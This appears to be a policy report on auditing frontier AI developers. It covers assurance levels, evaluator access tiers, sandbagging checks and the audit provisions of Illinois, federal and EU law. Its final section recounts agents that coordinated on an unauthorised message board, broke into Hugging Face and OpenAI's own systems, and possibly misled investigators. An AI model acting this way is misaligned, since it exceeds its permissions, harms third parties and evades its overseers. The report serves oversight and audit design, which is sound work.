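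For AI, Daley proposes that government agencies, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists test what a monitoring system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. They would agree beforehand which methods of evasion to try, disclose who funds the tests, publish margins of error and have others repeat the work. A panel that both sides trust would run the most sensitive tests and publish the conclusions without explaining how to cheat. Anyone who then demanded more access would have to support the demand with a test result, not just a hypothetical method of evasion.

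The precedent's weakness, as Daley acknowledges, is that it was slow. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI changes on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. If the hardware changes every year and a joint test takes nine months, the result stays current for only three months. The experts would have to agree on a procedure for repeating tests quickly, since any single figure would soon be out of date. They could begin without a treaty, and Daley suggests that parallel national exercises or unofficial ones would be enough to start with.

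### What the parties would have to want

Daley's design works only if both countries value advance warning of each other's next steps. He assumes that they expect development to continue, that neither thinks a small lead will become a lasting monopoly, and that the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefit of secrecy. A country that expects its lead to be decisive has no reason to warn the other of its next step, and the leading country is the more likely to expect this.

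The MIRI draft depends on a different belief, that superintelligence would threaten everyone, whoever builds it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, S would then be enormous, and almost any access would be worth granting. Scher and colleagues accept that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough, and that their treaty would give up the American lead. It is hard to imagine a state giving a rival's inspectors a veto over its training runs unless it holds this belief.

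Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider what inspections a treaty would need, leaving aside whether one is politically achievable. But their automatic triggers require states to give up, in advance, the power to decide when inspectors come.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any such agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, starting from the observation that AI could greatly increase a state's power. In that situation, Daley expects verification to fail because it "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

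If the two countries were more equal, they might be more willing to accept inspections, but they would also need more of them. The most thorough verification that Wan and colleagues found was between equal rivals. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

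## Assurance levels that tie depth to the confidence wanted

Whoever commissions an audit can decide how sure they need to be, then give the auditors as much access as that requires. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The idea comes partly from accounting, where a light review gives "limited assurance" and a full audit gives "reasonable assurance". The two lower levels roughly correspond to these, and the two higher ones are meant to catch deliberate deception, which financial auditors have a poor record of detecting.

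### From a few weeks' testing to treaty-grade checks

At AAL-1, auditors test one AI system for a few weeks or months. They mostly have black-box access, meaning they can question the system and read its answers. They also see its chain of thought and can switch off its safety filters. For nearly everything else, they rely on documents, a few interviews and signed statements from the company. If they find nothing wrong, a reader can conclude that the system has no glaring problems, but not that the company follows its own rules. Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions would not call such a light check an audit.

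An AAL-2 audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors get grey-box access, a partial view of the model's internal workings. They interview staff in several departments, read the records of important decisions, and read the company's safety case, which is its structured argument that a system is safe. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests and look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test. A good result means the company was probably not careless or selective in the areas the auditors examined.

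At AAL-3 the lead auditor stays for several years. The auditors have white-box access to every model, which means they can see all of its internals. They can question anyone relevant, read internal messages about safety, and review training runs and releases as they happen. Their conclusions are "highly likely to be true", but a reader who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on them when the stakes are very high.

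At AAL-4, several independently chosen teams check the company continuously and inspect its buildings without warning, while other specialists try to defeat the monitoring equipment. These checks should be reliable enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

| Level | Duration | What auditors still assume | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements are mostly true | Already |
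| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks or break the cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

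The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on large investments starting soon.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every developer whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest that a company might count as leading if, within the past year, it produced a system less than three months behind the best at the time. They want pilots of AAL-3 to start urgently, but do not say which companies should eventually reach it.

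None of the assurance levels, including "moderate assurance", specifies a probability of detection, so two auditors could award the same level after very different amounts of work. By contrast, an inspector who samples chips can report a 90% chance of finding a forbidden training run of a given size.

### What each level reveals about training

Most of the work at AAL-1 concerns a finished or nearly finished system. Auditors can query several checkpoints, but they rely on the company's own statements for information about the training process. At AAL-2 they also see samples of the training logs, part of the training data, and records of how the company allocated its computing power.

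AAL-3 is the first level at which auditors try to account for all of the company's computation. They use detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of how each model was trained, and software monitors for undisclosed training. AAL-4 adds attestation and destructive tests of sample chips.

An auditor at AAL-2, the level recommended for the leading companies, therefore cannot detect an undisclosed training run. That may be acceptable if the main worry is a badly tested product, but it is a serious gap if the audit is meant to check a limit on training, or if the most dangerous model is one the company keeps for its own use.

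Some of this gap looks avoidable. Counting chips needs no new technology, so an auditor could do it during an AAL-2 audit and at least establish how much computation the company could have done.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company claims that its staff monitored every training run above 10^25 FLOP last year. It lists 12 such runs and owns 100,000 chips as fast as NVIDIA's H100.

At AAL-1, an auditor reads the monitoring policy and the signed list, and asks the responsible staff how monitoring works. The auditor can conclude that the company has a policy and that nothing in the documents contradicts the claim. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take statements about computing power on trust.

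At AAL-2, the auditor might choose four of the 12 runs at random and compare their training logs with the monitoring records. If three of the 12 went unmonitored, the sample has a 75% chance of including at least one of them. If only one went unmonitored, the chance is 33%. With so few runs, it would make sense to examine all 12. The auditor could then conclude that the company monitored the runs it declared, provided that the records are genuine. An undeclared run would not be on the auditor's list.

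At AAL-3, the auditor can look for that thirteenth run by comparing the declared work with what the chips delivered. At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. If the declared training, experiments and customer requests account for 95% of this, the other 5% is enough for six hidden runs of 10^25 FLOP. The auditor can rule out a single undeclared run above about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, but not smaller runs, which the claim also covers. To rule those out, the auditor has to account for more than 99.2% of the computation. If the company owned a million chips, the auditor would have to account for more than 99.92%. The auditor would also have to check contracts and invoices for rented chips, and AAL-3 allows this check.

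At AAL-4, surprise visits and signed reports from the chips would show whether the company's figures were genuine. Employees could earn a reward for reporting computation missing from those figures. The auditor could then conclude that every run above 10^25 FLOP was monitored, even if the company had tried to hide one.

The auditor and the company also have to agree on what "monitored" means. If it means only that the monitoring software was switched on, the claim could be true even if staff ignored every alert.

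### When findings go out of date

An audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be downgraded or marked for review. A certificate could also expire after a fixed time. Companies would warn auditors of planned changes, and at the higher assurance levels software would detect many changes automatically. However, nobody has agreed how large a change has to be to count as material.

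In the example above, the finding about last year's 12 runs does not expire, but it is weak evidence about the next run if the company has since moved to a new cluster or replaced its monitoring software.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares four intervals between audits. An internal audit function checks a company's own controls and reports to its board. It is not independent enough to replace an outside audit, but its findings go out of date in the same way.

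| Interval | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | Governance and stable infrastructure | Findings may be out of date months before the next audit |
| Half-yearly or quarterly | Fast-changing models, and areas with a recent incident or unexpected capability | Takes much of the staff's time |
| Ad hoc, completed in six to eight weeks | Sudden problems outside the audit plan | Gives only limited assurance and disrupts staff who are handling the problem |
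| Continuous | Logs, access controls and other things that software can check | Costly to build, and somebody has to audit the software |

In most industries, internal auditors examine high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two to three years. AI companies change faster. Gomez and colleagues cite estimates that major models come out about every 110 days and that training compute doubles about every six months. At those rates, a company would release about three major models between annual audits, and its largest training run would grow fourfold. It would release at most one between quarterly audits, and its largest run would grow by about 40%.

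Quarterly audits would be hard to combine with AAL-2. If auditors start a three-month audit on the day a model comes out, they finish less than three weeks before the next release. Repeating the whole audit for each release would cost over $3 million a year, within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for AAL-3.

Auditors therefore have to decide which findings they can carry over. According to Gomez and colleagues, findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest. Findings about logging, access controls and monitoring systems are in between, because companies change these less often than they change models. For a training cluster, this supports the mix of deep, automatic and event-triggered checks that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

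### Three levels of access to a model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a narrower scheme for outsiders who test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon. The scheme is meant to specify what counts as "appropriate" access, which a European code of practice calls for but doesn't define.

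Their lowest level combines black-box access with basic information about the training data and safety measures. Evaluators can also query checkpoints and a version of the model not trained to refuse harmful requests. This level is for minor updates and low-risk models.

The middle level is for significant jumps in capability. Evaluators can train the model further on their own data and see the probability it assigns to each possible next word. They also get a detailed description of the company's own tests. Charnock and colleagues believe companies could already offer this level.

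At the highest level, evaluators have white-box access, full reports of internal tests and a detailed breakdown of the training data. This level is meant for when a model's release depends on the evaluators' results, or when better privacy technology makes such access safe.

The two lower levels both require at least 20 business days, and the highest requires more. It is odd that the middle level has the same minimum as the lowest, because Charnock and colleagues themselves say that evaluators usually need more time to use deeper access. In practice, companies have often allowed less than 20 business days, and outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

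None of these levels includes job logs, chip counts or records of computing power. An evaluator could examine every parameter of one model and still not know whether the company had secretly trained another. In the example of the 12 training runs, even full white-box access to the resulting models would reveal little about whether anyone had monitored the training.

### Does deeper access find more?

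Auditors who see more seem likely to find more, and in some cases one can show why. Suppose a model gives a forbidden one-word answer once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who can only ask questions needs about 2,300 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing that answer. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can read off the 0.1% in a single attempt. The advantage is smaller for long answers, because a model can word them in many ways.

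Charnock and colleagues also cite experimental studies of models with publicly available parameters, in which white-box methods were the most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour, vulnerabilities and possible sandbagging. They do not say how much more these methods found, and at the time outside evaluators had not tried them on the closed models of the leading companies. The studies also concern access to models, so they do not show that auditors who see more logs or visit more data centres find more violations.

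The evidence on records and staff comes from other industries. Gomez and colleagues mention the credit agency Equifax, which had written policies for handling security incidents but left known weaknesses unrepaired, and attackers exploited them in 2017. An auditor who read only the policies might have approved them. At Boeing, some employees certified parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the American aviation regulator. Brundage and colleagues report that 39% of these employees said in internal surveys that they felt undue pressure from management, which is hard to discover without asking staff.

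These cases show that a superficial audit can miss serious faults, but they don't show how many more an auditor would find at AAL-3 than at AAL-2. METR's pilot with four AI companies in early 2026 doesn't show this either, because no second team examined the same companies with less access.

Brundage and colleagues based their levels on practice in other industries and on their own experience. They recommend measuring whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, and paying independent teams to try to fool the monitoring. A more direct test would be to plant known faults in a model and its training records, and count how many of them auditors find at each level. Until somebody does this, we can only guess how much more confidence each level gives than the one below it, though the order of the levels is plausible.

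### Cost, scarce auditors, leaks and labels

Each level costs much more than the one below it, and a company that pays for thorough audits may be at a disadvantage to one that does not. Brundage and colleagues reply that automation could make audits cheaper, and that lower levels are enough where a mistake would do less harm. But they also expect auditors to need more computing power as the risks grow, which could cancel the savings. To keep companies that pay for thorough audits from being undercut, they suggest that governments buy AI services for sensitive uses only from audited developers, and they discuss requiring audits by law.

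Qualified auditors are scarce, and many of the best candidates own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would let them contribute to those audits if they disclose their holdings, but not lead them. They also want to train academic researchers and let specialised firms work together under one lead auditor. Auditors may refuse to audit the riskiest systems because they fear lawsuits far larger than their fees, so the proposal includes limited legal protection for those who follow good practice.

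Auditors' independence is harder to protect when they have so few potential clients. In other fields, an auditor should typically not get more than 10% or 15% of its income from one client. A firm that audited only frontier developers, all paying the same fee, would need at least seven clients to stay within a 15% limit and ten to stay within a 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI, unless auditors also take on other work.

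Deeper access also gives auditors more to leak. Charnock and colleagues warn that even the probabilities of a model's next words can reveal details of its design, and that a dishonest evaluator could misuse a version of the model that never refuses requests. They suggest that evaluators can work through an interface that keeps the parameters on the company's servers, with accounts that expire automatically. Companies can also divide sensitive information among several auditors so that none sees all of it. These precautions are reasonable for a month-long test but less reassuring at AAL-3, where auditors have access to every model for years. Technology that would let auditors test a model without seeing its secrets is still at an early stage. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

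Gomez and colleagues describe another way to limit leaks, in which the company's internal auditors examine the most sensitive material and outside specialists work from their answers. The secrets stay inside the company, but the outsiders have to trust its employees again.

Finally, companies could try to obtain a level with as little real scrutiny as possible. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger and propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American listed companies. It would set standards, check the quality of audits and withdraw the accreditation of bad auditors. The American body has repeatedly found auditors ticking boxes, so supervision reveals the problem but does not necessarily fix it. Who pays the auditor also matters. In the years before its collapse, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about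 as much for consulting as for auditing. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor.

A single assurance level for a whole audit can mislead, even if it was assigned honestly. In the example, an auditor might have tested a released model thoroughly enough for AAL-2 but accepted the list of training runs without checking it. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope and exclusions as well as its level, which would help people who read more than the level. For someone worried about hidden training, the most useful figure would be the share of the company's computation that the auditors could not explain.

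## Laws that fix the interval between audits

On 6 July 2026 Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that two similar laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not require this. A year is the usual interval for auditing company accounts, and nothing in the bill's texts or in reports of the debates suggests that anyone calculated it specifically for AI.

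### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The audit duty applies to developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This threshold exempts small firms, but also any well-funded laboratory that trains enormous models and sells little.

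The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the part of the Act on safety frameworks. A framework is the company's account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must cover, among other things, the security of unreleased model parameters, the response to incidents and the dangers of using models inside the company. Because the company writes the framework itself, the auditor mostly checks whether the company kept its own promises, which are easier to keep if they are vague.

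The audit covers training infrastructure mainly where it examines parameter security and internal use. The Act does not require the auditor to count chips or compare job logs with declared training runs. If a company claimed to have monitored all 12 of its large runs, an Illinois auditor might compare the monitoring records with the framework but would not have to check whether the company had done other large runs.

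The company must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes. It may require auditors to read these on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. The Act does not list a right to interview staff, test a model or enter a data centre, though an auditor could refuse to sign the report without those interviews, tests or visits. The depth of each audit will therefore depend on what the auditor and the company consider reasonable. The company chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

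The report must state whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, so a reader should be able to tell a deep audit from a shallow one. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, but within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

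A company that fails to commission an audit, or breaks its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at the second of their four assurance levels might cost $1 million or more, so the fine for skipping a first audit could be no more than the price of the audit. Bad publicity would probably deter a company more than the fine, since even $3 million is only 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

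### Why a year?

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the law, had introduced a bill of the same name in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's synopsis of that bill lists no audits. The General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which she filed on 11 May, included audits and already set the interval at one year.

Earlier bills had similar clauses. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a yearly audit and nearly the same report: the developer's steps to comply, any noncompliance, its internal controls and the lead auditor's signature. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act had a similar clause, which legislators dropped before they passed the bill in June 2025. An earlier version of California's SB 53 also included yearly audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed them. Illinois therefore seems to have taken the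 yearly interval from earlier bills, whose drafters probably took it from financial auditing.

Legislators changed almost everything else about the audit within days.

| | Amendment of 11 May | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | One year | One year |
| Audits begin | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor | Follows best practices | Also follows accepted auditing standards, has relevant expertise and no financial ties to the company |
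| Access | Unredacted materials as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, under the company's security rules |
| Faults to report | Any instance of noncompliance found | Material deviations |
| Report the state can request | Redacted only where federal law requires it | Redacted to protect trade secrets, security or public safety |

The Illinois General Assembly's copy of the Senate-passed bill already contains all these changes. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* dates the Senate vote to 21 May, after four floor amendments. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the emergency management agency, Anthropic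 and Secure AI, a non-profit that wanted the audits. Some of the changes made the auditor more independent, while others gave the company more control over what outsiders learn.

In the reported debates, opponents objected to the audits themselves and did not propose a different interval. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) quotes Jeremy Kudon, director of a startup coalition called the American Innovators Network, who complained that audits were an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers.

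The objection is weak against a law that applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, raised a better one when she told a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The Act doesn't define substantial compliance. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. His reply addresses doubts about the supply of auditors, but not about the standard they should apply.

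OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0.

### From twice a year to "at any time"

A federal bill could replace the Illinois audits before they begin. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft for comment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would require large developers to hire federally licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit them twice a year and whenever the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation asks (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

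On 23 July, the sponsors introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which drops the single half-yearly interval. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the duties depend on a developer's size over the previous 36 months.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
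| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Yearly compliance audit | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |
| Verifier's access | – | Unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time |

The continuing assessment also requires a harder judgement than the Illinois audit, because the verifier has to decide whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. There is no agreed way to measure either the risk or the benefits. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), each verifier would propose its own methods when applying for a licence. It could lose the licence if technology made those methods obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate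 remedy. The possibility of losing its licence gives a verifier a reason to inspect often and deeply, even without a prescribed number of visits.

Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. If the penalty applied to every day without a required audit, a year's delay could cost $365 million, more than 120 times the highest Illinois penalty for a repeated violation. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model.

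The bill had not reached a vote by the autumn. It was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On 17 September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said that a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

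The bill would also bar states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, and Trahan's summary names the Illinois law as a target. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, companies already above the thresholds would have to commission their first federal audits by December 2027, a few weeks before the Illinois duty begins.

### Rules without a fixed audit date

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets no interval for outside audits, but it allows inspections triggered by specific concerns. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can evaluate a model if the documents it requested are insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific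 panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including source code. Developers face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months and generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They also plan lighter tests at "trigger points", which can be based on the amount of training compute used. Independent evaluators normally test the models too, but a developer can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators.

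Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813, as first written, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, in return for some protection from lawsuits. Each body would have proposed its own approach to auditing, so the interval could have differed between them. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet independence standards, but would not have required developers to hire them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on disclosure by developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the independent verification in Illinois.

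The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press describes it as voluntary (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), so a company that postponed its audit would break its commitment without violating any law.

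### A yearly audit and five new models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model*, 2026) and Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). That is five major models in under eight months, not counting smaller ones. An auditor who finished in January and returned the following January would have missed all five.

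A yearly audit can still examine what happened since the last one if the company kept its records, but its findings come late. Suppose auditors start at the end of each year and work for three months, and the company publishes the report a month later. The public would learn of a breach 16 months later if it occurred on the first day of the year and four months later if it occurred on the last, with an average delay of ten months. Half-yearly audits would reduce the average only to seven months, because the audit and publication would still take four.

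Auditors could shorten this delay by warning the company or a regulator as soon as they find a serious problem, but the Illinois Act does not require them to. The Act also does not let the state order an additional audit, a power that the June draft of the federal bill would have given the director of the federal centre.

### How banks and reactors vary the interval

American law requires regulators to conduct a full on-site examination of each insured bank at least once every 12 months. They can wait 18 months if the bank has less than $3 billion in assets, is well capitalised and well managed, and has one of the two best ratings on a five-point scale. The bank must also face no formal enforcement proceeding and have had no change of control in the past year.

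Congress has raised the size limit several times, from $100 million in 1991 to $3 billion in 2018, far more than inflation would explain. The interval depends on a bank's condition because condition is related to risk, but the dollar limit is at least partly a political choice about how much supervision small banks should bear.

More frequent examinations also achieve little if nobody acts on the results. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its supervisors had found many of the weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time.

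The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ties inspection more closely to calculated risk. Under the system it introduced in 2000, every nuclear power plant receives a baseline programme of inspections, some of them by inspectors who work at the site. Where it can, the NRC rates a fault by how much the fault raises the yearly probability of reactor core damage.

| Rating | Added probability of core damage per year | Usual response to one such finding |
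|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in a million | Baseline inspections only |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection, including related weaknesses |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | An extensive inspection of the plant and its management |

An AI regulator could copy the structure but not the numbers, because nobody can calculate how much a disabled monitoring program adds to the yearly probability of a catastrophe. It could start with cruder categories, in which a missing signature might lead to a letter, an unmonitored training run to a second audit within three months, and false records to a resident auditor.

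Regular baseline inspections matter because warning signs can fail. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The plant's ratings had been green, so a regulator that inspected only after a bad rating would not have sent anyone.

### Dates or events

Illinois requires audits at fixed intervals, but it ties many of a developer's other deadlines to events. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, and explain a material change to its framework within 30 days. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

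Auditing every release would be the simplest alternative, but with releases this frequent, auditors would have time to examine only what had changed. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days from enactment to define a "substantial modification" of a model, and that definition could also determine when such a partial audit is due.

For anyone worried about models that a company never releases, a large training run is a better trigger for an audit. But the size threshold must not stay fixed. A one-gigawatt site with 340,000 of the newest processors, working at 40% of peak speed, performs 10^26 operations in about three days. If it did only runs of that size, it would trigger nearly 130 audits a year.

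A law could instead require an audit whenever a company plans a training run twice as large as any that auditors have examined. If the largest runs double every six months, as in the estimate Gomez and colleagues cite, that means two audits a year, falling to one if growth slows to one doubling a year. The schedule would adjust without new legislation, but a company could greatly improve its models through better algorithms without triggering an audit.

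Incidents are harder to use as audit triggers because the timing of the audit depends on how the law defines an incident. In Illinois, the theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so an audit triggered by the incident would come too late to protect the parameters. The FRONTIER Act counts the theft even if no one is hurt.

Every event trigger also depends on somebody noticing the event, and usually on the company reporting it. A developer that hides a training run or an incident would avoid the extra audit. A yearly audit does not depend on such a report, so it makes sense to keep one as a minimum and require extra audits after trigger events. Auditors could then use the yearly visit to check whether the company had reported every event that should have triggered an extra audit.

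## Evaluators placed inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

No American law required OpenAI or Anthropic to admit outside auditors in 2026, so evaluators had to negotiate the terms of every visit. In July OpenAI invited three researchers in for two days. By November it had agreements with four organisations, one of which was sending six people for four months. These agreements still gave evaluators much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

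### Six days after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws, and some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. The investigators were two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

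The team was due to spend two days on the premises, ending on the evening of 31 July. OpenAI then invited it back for 5 and 6 August, and again for 15 and 16 August. During the first two visits the researchers had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team noted in its second draft that this set was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from agents that had used the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300, so for four of the six days the team had roughly a fifth of the transcripts it eventually received.

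The researchers checked the larger set for gaps by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. If 3% of the board's messages had come from agents missing from the files, the sample would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such message. The researchers concluded that their files covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. However, OpenAI had also supplied the copy of the board, and the researchers did not look closely at how much the agents had communicated elsewhere.

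The team could not read all the transcripts, because most ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and a person who reads 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours to read one million tokens. The team therefore left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled it. OpenAI provided free use of the model, worth about $400,000. It also limited how fast the team could use the model, which partly determined how deep the investigation could go, and eventually raised the limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

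### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. According to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access to the system behind the message board on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The team's transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. The scope also excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The team had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs.

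METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents the day before the two sides reached their agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR thought a thorough investigation would need. The team received some of that access.

| What METR wanted for a thorough investigation | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
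| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of agents' activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origin of the behaviour was out of scope |

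OpenAI said it had deactivated the internal model after the attack, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Deactivating the model may have been sensible, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would do the same thing again.

The publication terms favoured OpenAI. METR could describe the general scope and conditions of its work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let METR publish 30 of them word for word, and METR had to paraphrase any others it used. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

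METR's researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after the next incident. They admitted in a footnote that this influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their findings. Any evaluator who needs an invitation to return has the same reason to be tactful, and most will not disclose it in their reports.

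In an overlapping exercise from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, though OpenAI employees accompanied them and their devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators had no right to disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted, so they could tell the public less about what was missing than the Hugging Face team could, despite having seen more of OpenAI's systems. METR had already done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, which it published in March.

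### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would accept them too.

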